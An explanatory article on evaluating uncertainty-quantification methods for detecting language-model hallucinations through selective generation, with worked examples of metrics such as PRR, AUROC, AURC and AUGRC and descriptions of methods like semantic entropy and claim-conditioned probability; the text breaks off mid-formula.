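# Evaluating uncertainty methods for detecting language-model hallucinations through selective generation

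## What does selective generation ask of an uncertainty score?

In selective generation, a system returns only some of a language model's answers and withholds the rest. It gives each answer an uncertainty score, a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong, and returns the answers that score below a threshold. This is a safeguard for applications where a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Researchers can also use it to test uncertainty scores. If withholding the highest-scoring answers leaves a better set, the score carries information about errors, and researchers can compare two scores by how much each improves the remaining set.

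### Token probabilities, sequence probability and perplexity

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the tokens already written, and one of these tokens is added to the answer. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, use the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. Suppose the answer consists of three tokens, "Har", "uki" and "Murakami", with made-up probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The sequence probability is their product, 0.36. Either its negative natural logarithm, 1.02, or one minus the sequence probability, 0.64, can serve as an uncertainty score, and both rank any set of answers in the same order.

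The product shrinks with every additional token. If the model had written "The winner was Haruki Murakami", with a probability of 0.9 for each of the three extra tokens, the sequence probability would drop to 0.26 and its negative logarithm would rise to 1.34, although the claim is the same. Perplexity adjusts for length by dividing the negative logarithm by the number of tokens and raising *e* to the result. This gives 1.41 for the short answer and 1.25 for the long one, so the longer wording is less uncertain by perplexity even though it is more uncertain by sequence probability.

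Both numbers describe a string of words, while a reader cares about the claim. This difference rarely matters for an image classifier, because its probability for "cat" is already the probability of a claim. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model has no fixed list of labels and produces a new distribution at every step. A correct answer may have a low sequence probability merely because it can be worded well in many ways. Some later methods try to address this, including semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning.

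### Three kinds of failure under one name

The Murakami answer is wrong (Jon Fosse won), but whether it is a hallucination depends on the definition. In the broadest usage, a hallucination is fluent text containing a claim that the relevant evidence contradicts or does not support. What counts as relevant evidence has changed over time. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers in machine translation first used the word for output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers in summarisation applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one, and the word later came to cover false statements about the world in general. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the word for confident, plausible falsehoods. They asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different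 wrong expansions, and none of the chatbots said it didn't know.

At least three failures hide in this history, and they come apart in practice:

- **A false answer** conflicts with the facts, as the Murakami answer does.
- **An unsupported answer** departs from the text supplied with the question. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, imagine a document which states that the 2024 Olympics took place in Cape Town. Asked what the document says, a model that replies "Paris" is right about the world and still fails the task.
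- **An answer about something that does not exist** has no correct version to compare it with. Bang and colleagues' example is a description of Storyhouse, an invented bookshop in Hong Kong. The right response is to reject the premise.

Bang and colleagues would not count every false answer as a hallucination. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it therefore names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, they would call its answer outdated but consistent with what the model learned.

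No uncertainty score measures any of these failures directly. Sequence probability measures how much probability the model assigned to its own text, and its formula has no term for the Nobel records, the supplied document or the existence of a bookshop. We can still expect some connection with error. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, a model can do little better than spread its probability over many dates, so whichever date it prints will tend to have a low probability. But the connection fails when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that systematic errors of this kind can escape methods that look for disagreement between repeated answers.

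In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) gave French and German sentences to a group of models trained to translate English into German. The models often copied the input with high confidence, and measures of total uncertainty were lower for these useless copies than for translations of ordinary English.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, computed 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks with three models and found that the scores' association with hallucination varied widely and was often weak. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, separated confident errors from answers that openly express doubt, and found that the detection methods they re-evaluated flagged the doubtful answers more often than the confident errors. So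 if a test set marks "I'm not sure, but maybe 1987" as a wrong answer, a score can get good results from answers that already warn the reader they may be wrong. Of 24 first authors whom Kim and colleagues surveyed, 23 said that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said that their own work had done so.

### The procedure, and what it requires

Selective generation tests whether answers with higher uncertainty scores are worse on average, by whatever quality measure the experimenter has chosen. This is a weaker claim than that the score detects hallucinations.

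Suppose a model answers ten questions, six of them correctly. An uncertainty method scores each answer, and the experimenter withholds the three most uncertain, which is a rejection rate of 30% and a coverage of 70%. If all three are wrong, six of the seven remaining answers are correct, and accuracy rises from 60% to 86%. Withholding three at random would leave accuracy at 60% on average, and withholding three correct answers would lower it to 43%. Repeating this at every rejection rate gives a curve, which the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) summarizes as one number, 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

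Selective generation uses only the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten would remove the same three answers, so a score of 0.7 need not mean a 70% chance of error. A method can also do well without explaining why an answer is wrong. But the score must rank answers to *different* questions on a single scale. A method that reliably picks the better of two answers about Murakami is of no use here if it cannot rank the answer about Murakami against the one about the bookshop.

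The score should also concern the specific answer the model gave. Kang and colleagues distinguish scores for a question alone, which reflect how unreliable the model's responses to it are likely to be, from scores for a question together with a particular answer. The difference in performance can be large. On English-to-German translation, a measure that Malinin and Gales built from the probabilities of the tokens actually written reached a PRR of 0.46, while a counterpart that used all the tokens the models might have written at each step reached 0.28. Malinin and Gales attribute this gap to the first measure assessing the translation itself, while the second mixes in information about alternatives that the models did not output.

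Researchers can rank all the answers in an experiment, but in use the answers arrive one at a time, so the threshold has to be set beforehand. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets it with a calibration set, a batch of earlier answers whose correctness is known.

When a system withholds an answer, what it does next depends on the application. It may abstain and tell the user that it has no answer, pass the question to a person or to a stronger and more expensive model, or search for documents and try again. Some of these outcomes are much worse than others, but the usual comparison ignores this and measures only the answers that remain. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* that researchers rarely evaluate uncertainty methods as part of the whole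 policy for abstaining, or check whether that policy can work at low error rates.

Ordinary accuracy cannot replace this test because it counts a withheld answer as a failure. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. Using an uncertainty score to withhold answers cannot improve a system's accuracy, since withholding an answer can lose a point but never gain one.

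### From the reject option to generated text

The idea is much older than language models. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace it to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970 on classifiers with a reject option, which may decline to label an input. They describe such a system as a pair: a classifier *f*, and a selection function *g* that equals 1 when the system accepts an input and 0 when it rejects it. (They also allow values in between, for systems that reject at random.) Coverage is the average of *g*. Risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs:

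risk = E[loss × *g*] / E[*g*]

In the ten-question example with all three withheld answers wrong, coverage is 0.7 and risk is one in seven. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the trade-off between risk and coverage in an idealised setting where some available classifier makes no errors. In that setting, the best strategy for reaching zero risk is to reject every input on which the classifiers that fit the training data disagree. They note that this strategy differs from the commonly used heuristic of applying a threshold to a confidence score, which selective generation has adopted.

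Malinin and Gales applied the test to sequences of words. They gradually replaced machine translations and speech transcripts with the reference text, starting with the most uncertain, to simulate correction by a human who makes no mistakes. Their best measures of total uncertainty reached a PRR between 0.66 and 0.72 on speech, but only 0.39 and 0.46 on the two translation tasks. They attributed part of the gap to BLEU, the metric they used for translation. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, so a good translation in different words gets a low score. This lowers the PRR of a method that rightly gives such a translation low uncertainty.

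In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) use the name "selective generation" by analogy with selective prediction in classification. They removed the most uncertain outputs instead of replacing them, and plotted the average quality of the rest. They were interested in unfamiliar inputs. For example, a summariser trained on BBC articles would sometimes summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". The rank correlation between perplexity and human ratings of the summaries (where 1 would mean an identical order) was a modest 0.26 on BBC articles and 0.07 on chat dialogues. Adding a measure of how far an input or output lay from the training data improved the ranking across the combined datasets.

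Researchers working on general-purpose language models adopted this design. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) applies it to question answering, translation and summarisation.

### Five choices in every comparison

Comparing uncertainty scores this way requires choosing a model, a set of questions or other inputs, the uncertainty methods, a way to label answers as good or bad, and a metric. Three of the studies above made the following choices.

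| Choice | Malinin and Gales | Ren and colleagues | Agnimo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Groups of translation and speech-recognition models | One summariser, one translator | Three chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters |
| Questions or inputs | News sentences, recorded speech | News, dialogues and forum posts; sentences from several domains | Tasks with a supplied text, short factual questions, long factual answers, nonexistent things |
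| Uncertainty methods | Measures of total uncertainty and of disagreement within the group | Perplexity, distance from the training data, combinations | 46 scores, plus answer length as a baseline |
| Labelling | Comparison with reference texts | Human ratings and automatic quality scores | Human annotation, and a language model as judge |
| Metric | PRR | Quality plotted against the share withheld | PRR, AUROC (how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones) and a check on rank order |

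The methods differ in how much access to the model they need and in whether they train on answers marked right or wrong. White-box methods need the model's probabilities or internal states, while black-box methods need only the generated text, so they also work on models that a company offers solely through an online service. Supervised methods learn from marked answers, and unsupervised methods compute their scores without them. These two distinctions are independent. Methods that measure distance from the training data fall between supervised and unsupervised, because they must be fitted to example texts but don't need those examples marked right or wrong.

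An experimenter cannot always make the five choices separately. Agnimo and colleagues wanted human labels for answers based on a supplied text, so they used RAGTruth, a collection of existing responses in which annotators had marked unsupported passages. This determined which models they could test, since only three of the six that had produced the responses were small and open-weight. New responses would have had no labels, so the researchers fed the old ones back through the models to recover the token probabilities. The labels also determined what counted as an error in each task. On RAGTruth, a true statement is an error if the supplied text does not support it. On the questions about nonexistent things, an answer is an error if it fails to reject the premise. On the short factual questions, the researchers first removed every answer in which the model had abstained, then counted an answer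 as an error if it did not match a reference answer. The order of the 46 scores changed substantially from one setting to another.

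## How is a method scored when answers may be withheld?

A metric turns an uncertainty score's ranking of answers into one number. Several metrics are in common use, and they can disagree about which of two methods is better even when both methods rank the same answers. Five answers are enough to show this, and few enough to work through by hand. Suppose a model answers five questions, three of them correctly, and two uncertainty methods put the answers in order from least to most uncertain:

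- **Method A:** right, wrong, right, right, wrong
- **Method B:** right, right, wrong, wrong, right

The answers Method B is most confident in are correct, but it also rates a correct answer as the most uncertain. Method A rates a wrong answer as the most uncertain, but it ranks another wrong answer second in confidence.

### The quality–rejection curve

If q₁, q₂, …, qₙ are the quality scores of *n* answers, ordered from least to most uncertain, then the average after keeping only the first *k* is

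Q(k) = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_k) / k

and the quality–rejection curve plots Q(k) against the rejection rate, 1 − k/n. When quality is simply 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, Q(k) is accuracy, and the plot is an accuracy–rejection curve. It should climb if the score is informative and stay nearly flat if it is not, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) explains.

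Two reference curves provide a scale for judging a method. Random rejection gives a flat line at the model's overall accuracy, here 0.60. The oracle curve comes from a perfect ranking, which withholds the worst answers first.

| Answers kept | Rejection rate | Method A | Method B | Oracle | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 3/5 = 0.600 | 3/5 = 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 20% | 3/4 = 0.750 | 2/4 = 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.600 |
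| 3 | 40% | 2/3 = 0.667 | 2/3 = 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 60% | 1/2 = 0.500 | 2/2 = 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 80% | 1/1 = 1.000 | 1/1 = 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| **Average** | | **0.703** | **0.753** | **0.870** | **0.600** |

The averages in the last row, 0.703 for A and 0.753 for B, serve as the areas under the accuracy–rejection curves.

### The prediction rejection ratio

An area of 0.703 is hard to interpret alone, since a random ranking already reaches 0.600 and no ranking could exceed 0.870. The prediction rejection ratio puts the area on a scale between those two values:

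PRR = (AUC of the method − AUC of random) / (AUC of the oracle − AUC of random)

Method A's PRR is (0.703 − 0.600) / (0.870 − 0.600) = 0.103 / 0.270 = 0.38. Method B's is 0.153 / 0.270 = 0.57. So A achieves 38% of the gain that a perfect ranking would bring, and B achieves 57%. A ranking worse than random gives a negative PRR (*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, 2025).

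The PRR formula accepts graded quality scores as well as right-or-wrong labels, so a summary with a quality score of 0.7 can enter the average as 0.7. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) names this as PRR's advantage over metrics that need discrete labels. It uses accuracy for multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, a trained metric for translations, and AlignScore for other tasks. However, PRR always depends on the quality score used.

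The PRR also depends on small decisions that papers seldom report. Agnimo and colleagues, who do report theirs, evaluate the curve at 101 rejection rates, estimate the random baseline from 1,000 shuffles, and assign a quality of one to the empty set that remains at 100% rejection. The last choice doesn't affect the PRR, because it adds the same amount to all three areas and cancels out. Their rule for ties, which keeps answers with equal scores in their original order, may matter more. Some methods count the different meanings among ten sampled answers, so they can produce at most ten distinct scores for thousands of answers, and the order of the data file then decides part of the ranking. A method that gave every answer the same score would get a PRR of 1 if the file listed the right answers first.

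### AUROC and the risk–coverage curve

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. Two wrong and three right answers make six such pairs. In method A's ranking, the wrong answer in second place is more uncertain than one right answer, and the wrong answer in last place is more uncertain than all three. That makes four correctly ordered pairs out of six, or an AUROC of 0.67. In method B's ranking, the wrong answers in third and fourth place are each more uncertain than two of the right answers, which also makes four pairs out of six and gives the same AUROC.

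AUROC needs yes-or-no labels, which is awkward when quality comes in degrees. Vashurin and colleagues object that researchers then have to choose a threshold for the quality score, and that their choices have been quite arbitrary, so results from different papers are not comparable. Agnimo and colleagues had this problem with long factual answers, which they scored from 0 to 1 by the number and share of supported claims. They counted every answer below 0.5 as an error to compute AUROC, but could compute PRR from the scores directly.

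The risk–coverage curve contains the same information as the accuracy–rejection curve, but it plots the error rate among returned answers against coverage. The area under it is the AURC, and lower is better. In the example, AURC is 1 − 0.703 = 0.297 for A, 0.247 for B and 0.130 for the oracle. The oracle's AURC is above zero because even a perfect ranking has to return some wrong answers at high coverage. The excess AURC (E-AURC) subtracts the oracle's AURC, which leaves 0.167 for A and 0.117 for B.

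With yes-or-no labels these areas and PRR all carry the same ranking information, since

PRR = 1 − E-AURC / (AURC of random − AURC of the oracle)

For A, that is 1 − 0.167/0.270 = 0.38, as before. On a fixed set of answers, the last two areas are the same for every method, so reporting the accuracy–rejection area, AURC, E-AURC and whole-curve PRR gives the same comparison four times.

The areas separate A from B, while AUROC does not, because a wrong answer affects the areas more the higher it is ranked. A wrong answer in second place lowers the accuracy when the system keeps two, three, four or five answers, so it adds 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 1.28 to the sum of the error rates. For first to fifth place, the amounts are 2.28, 1.28, 0.78, 0.45 and 0.20. Method A's errors, in second and fifth place, add up to 1.48, and method B's, in third and fourth place, to 1.23. Dividing these sums by five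 gives the two AURC values. Swapping a wrong answer with a neighbouring right one changes AUROC by the same amount, one pair, wherever in the ranking the swap happens.

### Stopping at 50% rejection

Many papers compute PRR only over the first half of the curve. In the example, this leaves the steps that keep five, four and three answers:

- Method A: (0.600 + 0.750 + 0.667) / 3 = 0.672
- Method B: (0.600 + 0.500 + 0.667) / 3 = 0.589
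- Oracle: (0.600 + 0.750 + 1.000) / 3 = 0.783
- Random: 0.600

On the first half of the curve, PRR is (0.672 − 0.600) / (0.783 − 0.600) = 0.39 for A and (0.589 − 0.600) / (0.783 − 0.600) = −0.06 for B. Method B clearly led on the whole curve but is slightly worse than random on this half.

All of B's advantage came from the two steps that this version leaves out. When the system keeps only two answers or one, B's accuracy is perfect, 0.40 above random. In the earlier steps, B is 0.10 below random once and 0.07 above it once. The truncation also makes an error in first place count exactly as much as one in third, because every remaining step keeps the three most confident answers. B therefore gets no extra credit for having its two most confident answers correct.

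Papers that stop at 50% rejection give two reasons. The first is that a system that withholds more than half of its answers is of little use. Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), who test uncertainty scores for text-generating diffusion models in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, call such rejection rates "typically impractical", and Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) say much the same in *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*. The second reason, given in both *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) and *ReDAct* (2026), which concerns agents that defer uncertain decisions, is that heavy rejection can artificially inflate the quality measure. The far end of the curve rests on very few answers. With a test set of 2,000, everything beyond 99% rejection depends on at most 20. *Addressing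 Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) mentions reports of artefacts beyond 50% and suggests that imperfect correctness labels might be involved, but does not test this.

Agnimo and colleagues integrate from 0 to 1. The best argument for doing so comes from work on image classifiers. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that anyone developing a general method needs a metric that covers all thresholds, because the right threshold depends on an application that the developer doesn't know. (They accept a partial area when some range of coverage is known to be irrelevant.)

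How much rejection is practical also depends on how often the model is wrong. On the short factual questions that Agnimo and colleagues used, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 got 1,637 of 1,767 answers wrong. After withholding half of all the answers using a perfect ranking, only 15% of the rest would be right. About 85% would have to be withheld before right answers outnumbered wrong ones. For this model, a PRR that stops at 50% therefore covers only settings in which most of the remaining answers are wrong. Probably nobody should deploy such a model for such questions, in which case the comparison is of little practical interest at any cut-off.

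Some researchers stop much earlier. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports PRR over the first 10% of the curve for one speech dataset and the first 30% for another. These cutoffs match the share of hallucinations in each dataset, so a perfect ranking would have removed every hallucination by that point.

Two PRR figures can differ because of the cut-off alone, and in the example the difference is large enough to reverse the ranking. No formula converts one version into the other, because the truncated figure doesn't depend on the order of the answers within the half that is never rejected. For sequence probability, Seleznyov and colleagues report a PRR of 0.805 on questions about a supplied passage, counting rejection up to 50%, while Agnimo and colleagues report 0.36 on short questions without a passage, over the whole curve. The models,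 tasks and quality scores also differ, so a reader cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the cut-off. It can also be hard to find out which version a paper used. Vashurin and colleagues name no cut-off in the paragraph where they define PRR, yet *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* cites them as the precedent for stopping at 50%.

### The case against AURC

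Traub and colleagues' main target is AURC, the most common summary of selective classification. They object to the steep weights described above. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) give these weights an exact form in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. For an unlimited supply of answers, AURC is the average loss after multiplying each answer's loss by

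−ln(1 − G)

where G is the share of answers with equal or lower confidence. An error at the median of the ranking has a weight of 0.69. At the 90th percentile of confidence the weight is 2.3, at the 99th it is 4.6, and it grows without limit towards the top. The weights average to one, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with its emphasis moved towards confident errors.

According to Traub and colleagues, this emphasis can make a worse system look better. In one of their constructed examples, a score with lower accuracy and AUROC than another gets a better AURC. They also found a real case on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, where one system had higher accuracy and AUROC than another but a worse AURC. The more accurate system made 446 errors, and a handful of very confident ones did most of the harm to its AURC. Traub and colleagues found that many of the photographs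 behind these errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. For anyone who tests language models, this is the most worrying part of their case, because labels there are noisy too.

Their replacement changes the denominator. The usual risk divides the number of wrong answers returned by the number of answers returned. Generalized risk divides it by the number of all answers, including those withheld. When method A keeps two answers and one of them is wrong, the usual risk is 1/2 and the generalized risk is 1/5. The area under this new curve is the AUGRC, and lower is again better. With yes-or-no labels it depends only on AUROC and accuracy:

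AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

This gives 0.33 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.16 for both A and B. They tie because each returns five wrong answers in total across the steps. As the system keeps five, four, three, two and one answers, A returns 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 wrong ones, and B returns 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0.

Switching from AURC to AUGRC affects rankings in practice, at least for images. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores by both metrics on six datasets, the top three changed on five.

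It is less clear whether AURC is wrong to weight confident errors so heavily. Traub and colleagues require a metric to improve whenever accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays fixed, which AURC does not always do. But a user who will act only on the two most confident answers in the example should prefer method B, and AUGRC cannot reflect that preference. The steep weights suit someone who expects to work at low coverage. They are a poor default when nobody has chosen a coverage and a few bad labels could decide the result. The same objection applies to whole-curve PRR, which ranks methods on a fixed set of answers exactly as AURC does. Stopping the curve at 50% removes much of the problem by flattening the weights over the more confident half, although the papers that do this give other reasons.

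Zhou and colleagues keep AURC and study how well a finite test set estimates it. They show that the usual calculation is biased but approaches the true value as the number of test items, n, grows, with an error that shrinks at a rate of about √(ln n / n). They tested this on images and product reviews, with samples of 8 to 1,024 items. SELE, which other researchers had proposed as an easily computed lower bound on AURC, did not reliably get closer to the true value with more data. Their formulas also show that a test set gives the least accurate weights for the most confident answers, which count most in AURC. With 1,000 answers, the expected squared error in the weight of the most confident answer is more than a thousand times that of an answer in the middle of the confidence ranking.

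### What happens when the model gets better

If a new model makes fewer errors but its uncertainty score ranks them no better than before, AURC still falls and the accuracy–rejection area still rises, because both depend on the model's accuracy. AUGRC also improves. Traub and colleagues designed it that way because they want a metric for the whole system to reward a model for avoiding errors as well as for detecting them.

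E-AURC still depends on the model's error rate, although it was meant to measure only how well a score ranks answers. On a large test set, a random score has an E-AURC of −(1 − e) × ln(1 − e), where *e* is the model's error rate. That is 0.31 for a model that is wrong 40% of the time and 0.09 for one that is wrong 10% of the time. Lower values are better, so the random score looks more than three times better on the second model, though it is equally uninformative on both.

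PRR is 0 in both cases, which is why several papers prefer it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* describes PRR as independent of classification performance. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) uses it as the main metric because it is robust to imbalance between right and wrong answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues consider it less sensitive to this imbalance than AUROC.

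These claims hold for random and perfect rankings, but only roughly for rankings in between. For example, a score might rank half of the wrong answers as the most uncertain and scatter the other half at random among the right ones. Its AUROC is 0.75 at any error rate e, but its whole-curve PRR on a large test set is ln(1 − e/2) / ln(1 − e), which falls from 0.49 when 10% of the answers are wrong to 0.32 when 80% are. AUROC is more stable than PRR in this respect.

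The confusion may go back to a change in what PRR measures. Malinin and Gales replaced uncertain outputs with the reference text instead of removing them. A replaced answer stays in the denominator, and Traub and colleagues note that the resulting curve corresponds to their generalized risk. With yes-or-no labels, a PRR computed from that curve is independent of accuracy and equals 2 × AUROC − 1. In the five-answer example, the area is 0.16 for both methods, 0.20 for a random ranking and 0.08 for a perfect one, so the PRR is (0.20 − 0.16) / (0.20 − 0.08) = 0.33. Later papers kept the name and the formula but averaged over only the remaining answers, so their PRR is no longer exactly independent of accuracy. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) makes the weaker claim that PRR is "largely invariant" to accuracy.

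### Which figures to report together

| Metric | What it rewards | Needs yes-or-no labels? | Moves with the model's accuracy? | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Wrong answers ranked as more uncertain than right ones, all pairs equal | Yes | No | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy–rejection area | Accurate remaining answers, with most weight on the confident end | No, if average quality replaces accuracy | Yes | 0.70 | 0.75 |
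| AURC (lower is better) | The same, expressed as errors | No, if a graded loss replaces errors | Yes | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| E-AURC (lower is better) | Closeness to a perfect ranking | No, as for AURC | Yes, despite its purpose | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| PRR, whole curve | Share of a perfect ranking's gain | No | Somewhat | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| PRR, up to 50% | The same, at moderate rejection rates | No | Somewhat | 0.39 | −0.06 |
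| AUGRC (lower is better) | Few wrong answers returned, out of all answers | No, if a graded loss replaces errors | Yes, by design | 0.16 | 0.16 |

When every method scores the same answers, PRR is a sensible main metric, provided the paper states the quality score and the cut-off. Reporting PRR at both cut-offs takes little extra work, because both values come from the same ranking. If the methods rank in the same order at both, the choice of cut-off did not affect which method came out ahead. If the order changes, as in the example, readers need to see the curves, which show the rejection rate at which one method overtakes the other.

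AUROC should accompany PRR whenever the labels are naturally yes or no. It requires no choice of cut-off and gives no extra weight to the most confident answers, so it helps check whether a result depends on either. Vazhentsev and colleagues report both metrics. Agnimo and colleagues add a rank-calibration error, for which they sort the answers by uncertainty into ten equally large groups and check whether average quality falls from one group to the next as uncertainty rises.

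The model's plain accuracy should always accompany these figures. From it, readers can work out how much a perfect ranking could have gained and what share of answers a system would have to withhold to remove every error. Accuracy is essential when the methods being compared change the answers themselves. *The Cost of Reasoning* studies such a case, vision-language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Reasoning can change both the answers and the confidence in them, so the paper uses PRR to evaluate the ranking and AUGRC to evaluate the system as a whole. The two metrics can favor different models. A model that is right 90% of the time and has a random uncertainty score gets an AUGRC of 0.05, while one that is right half the time and has a fairly good score, with an AUROC of 0.75, gets 0.19. The first model returns far fewer wrong answers, although the second has the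 better uncertainty method.

All of these figures except plain accuracy average over many thresholds, while a deployed system uses one. An evaluation for a particular application should also report the error rate and coverage at the intended threshold.

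## Which unsupervised methods must a new one beat?

A PRR of 0.5 is hard to judge without knowing how methods that need less compute score on the same answers. Researchers have proposed dozens of unsupervised methods, but most are variations on a few ideas. They either work from a single answer or sample several and measure how much the answers disagree.

### Scores from a single answer

Sequence probability and perplexity use only the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. Token entropy also takes in the tokens that it could have written. The entropy at one position is

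H = −Σ p(v) × ln p(v)

summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and mean token entropy averages H over the answer. Suppose the written token had a probability of 0.5. If one alternative had the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If fifty alternatives had 0.01 each, it is 2.65. Sequence probability is the same in both cases.

The extra information can mislead, because many of the alternatives may be other wordings of the same claim. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to count only the alternatives that matter. It swaps each token for the model's most probable alternatives and runs an entailment model, a small classifier that judges whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The score for a token is

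CCP = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)]

and the uncertainty of the answer is one minus the product of these scores. Suppose a model writes "Murakami is a novelist", and its probabilities for the last word were 0.5 for "novelist", 0.3 for "writer", 0.1 for "painter" and 0.1 for "Japanese". If the entailment model accepts "writer" as compatible and "painter" as a contradiction, CCP is 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. "Japanese" would begin a different kind of claim, so it drops out. Sequence probability would use 0.5 for the same word.

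TokenSAR keeps the probabilities of the written tokens but weights them by relevance. The relevance of a token is one minus the similarity between the text with it and the text without it. After scaling these values so that the weights *w* add up to one,

TokenSAR = −Σ w × ln p

TokenSAR would be 0.34 for both of the earlier answers, "Haruki Murakami" and "The winner was Haruki Murakami", if the first three words of the longer answer had no relevance and the three tokens of the name had equal weights. The logarithm of perplexity falls from 0.34 for the shorter answer to 0.22 for the longer one, only because the three extra words are easy to predict.

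Other methods ask the model to assess its answer. For P(True), the experimenter shows the model the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is true, and takes one minus the probability of the token "True" as the uncertainty. If that probability is unavailable, the experimenter can ask repeatedly and count how often the model replies "True". For verbalised confidence, the prompt asks for a number or a phrase such as "very likely", either with the answer or just after it.

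### Scores from several answers

Semantic entropy deals with differences in wording by comparing whole answers. The experimenter samples several answers to one question and groups those that entail each other, meaning that each follows from the other. With K samples, of which nₘ fall into group *m*,

semantic entropy = −Σ (nₘ / K) × ln Pₘ

where Pₘ is the summed sequence probability of the answers in the group. Without access to probabilities, the share nₘ/K can stand in for Pₘ.

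Suppose ten sampled answers to the Nobel question are all worded differently, but six name Murakami, three name Fosse and one names Annie Ernaux. Semantic entropy, calculated from each name's share of the answers, is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90. Entropy over the ten different strings would be 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers. If all ten answers had named Murakami, semantic entropy would be zero.

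Papers use the name "semantic entropy" for more than one formula. Vashurin and colleagues weight each group by its size, as above, while Kang and colleagues give a version that averages −ln Pₘ over the groups equally. If Pₘ is taken to be each group's share of the answers, the weighted version gives 0.33 for a nine-to-one split and 0.69 for an even split. The unweighted version gives 1.20 and 0.69, so it rates near-unanimous answers as more uncertain than evenly split ones. A paper that uses semantic entropy as a baseline should therefore state its formula.

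Similarity-graph methods avoid sorting answers into groups. They fill a K × K matrix with the similarity of every pair of answers, for example the entailment model's probability that one follows from the other, averaged over both directions. The degree of an answer, Dᵢ, is the sum of its row, including its similarity to itself. The degree-matrix score is

U = 1 − (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_K) / K²

or one minus the average similarity. In the Nobel example, if similarity is 1 within a group and 0 otherwise, the degrees add up to 36 + 9 + 1 = 46 and U is 0.54. Real similarities lie in between, which helps when an entailment model matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C.

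U is a score for the question because it is the same whichever answer the system returns. Dᵢ/K measures confidence in one answer, here 0.6 for an answer naming Murakami and 0.1 for the one naming Ernaux. EigV and eccentricity use the same matrix. EigV computes a continuous version of the number of groups (exactly 3 in this example), and eccentricity treats the answers as points and measures their spread around the centre. Lexical similarity averages the word overlap between pairs of answers and doesn't use an entailment model.

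SAR ("shifting attention to relevance") converts each sample's TokenSAR into a probability, adds the probabilities of the other samples in proportion to their similarity to it, and averages the negative logarithms of the results. Several versions of the same answer therefore lower the uncertainty score, even if each wording was improbable.

CoCoA is a newer combination and scores the answer that the system will return. Kang and colleagues give it as

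U = (1 − p) × average of (1 − sᵢ)

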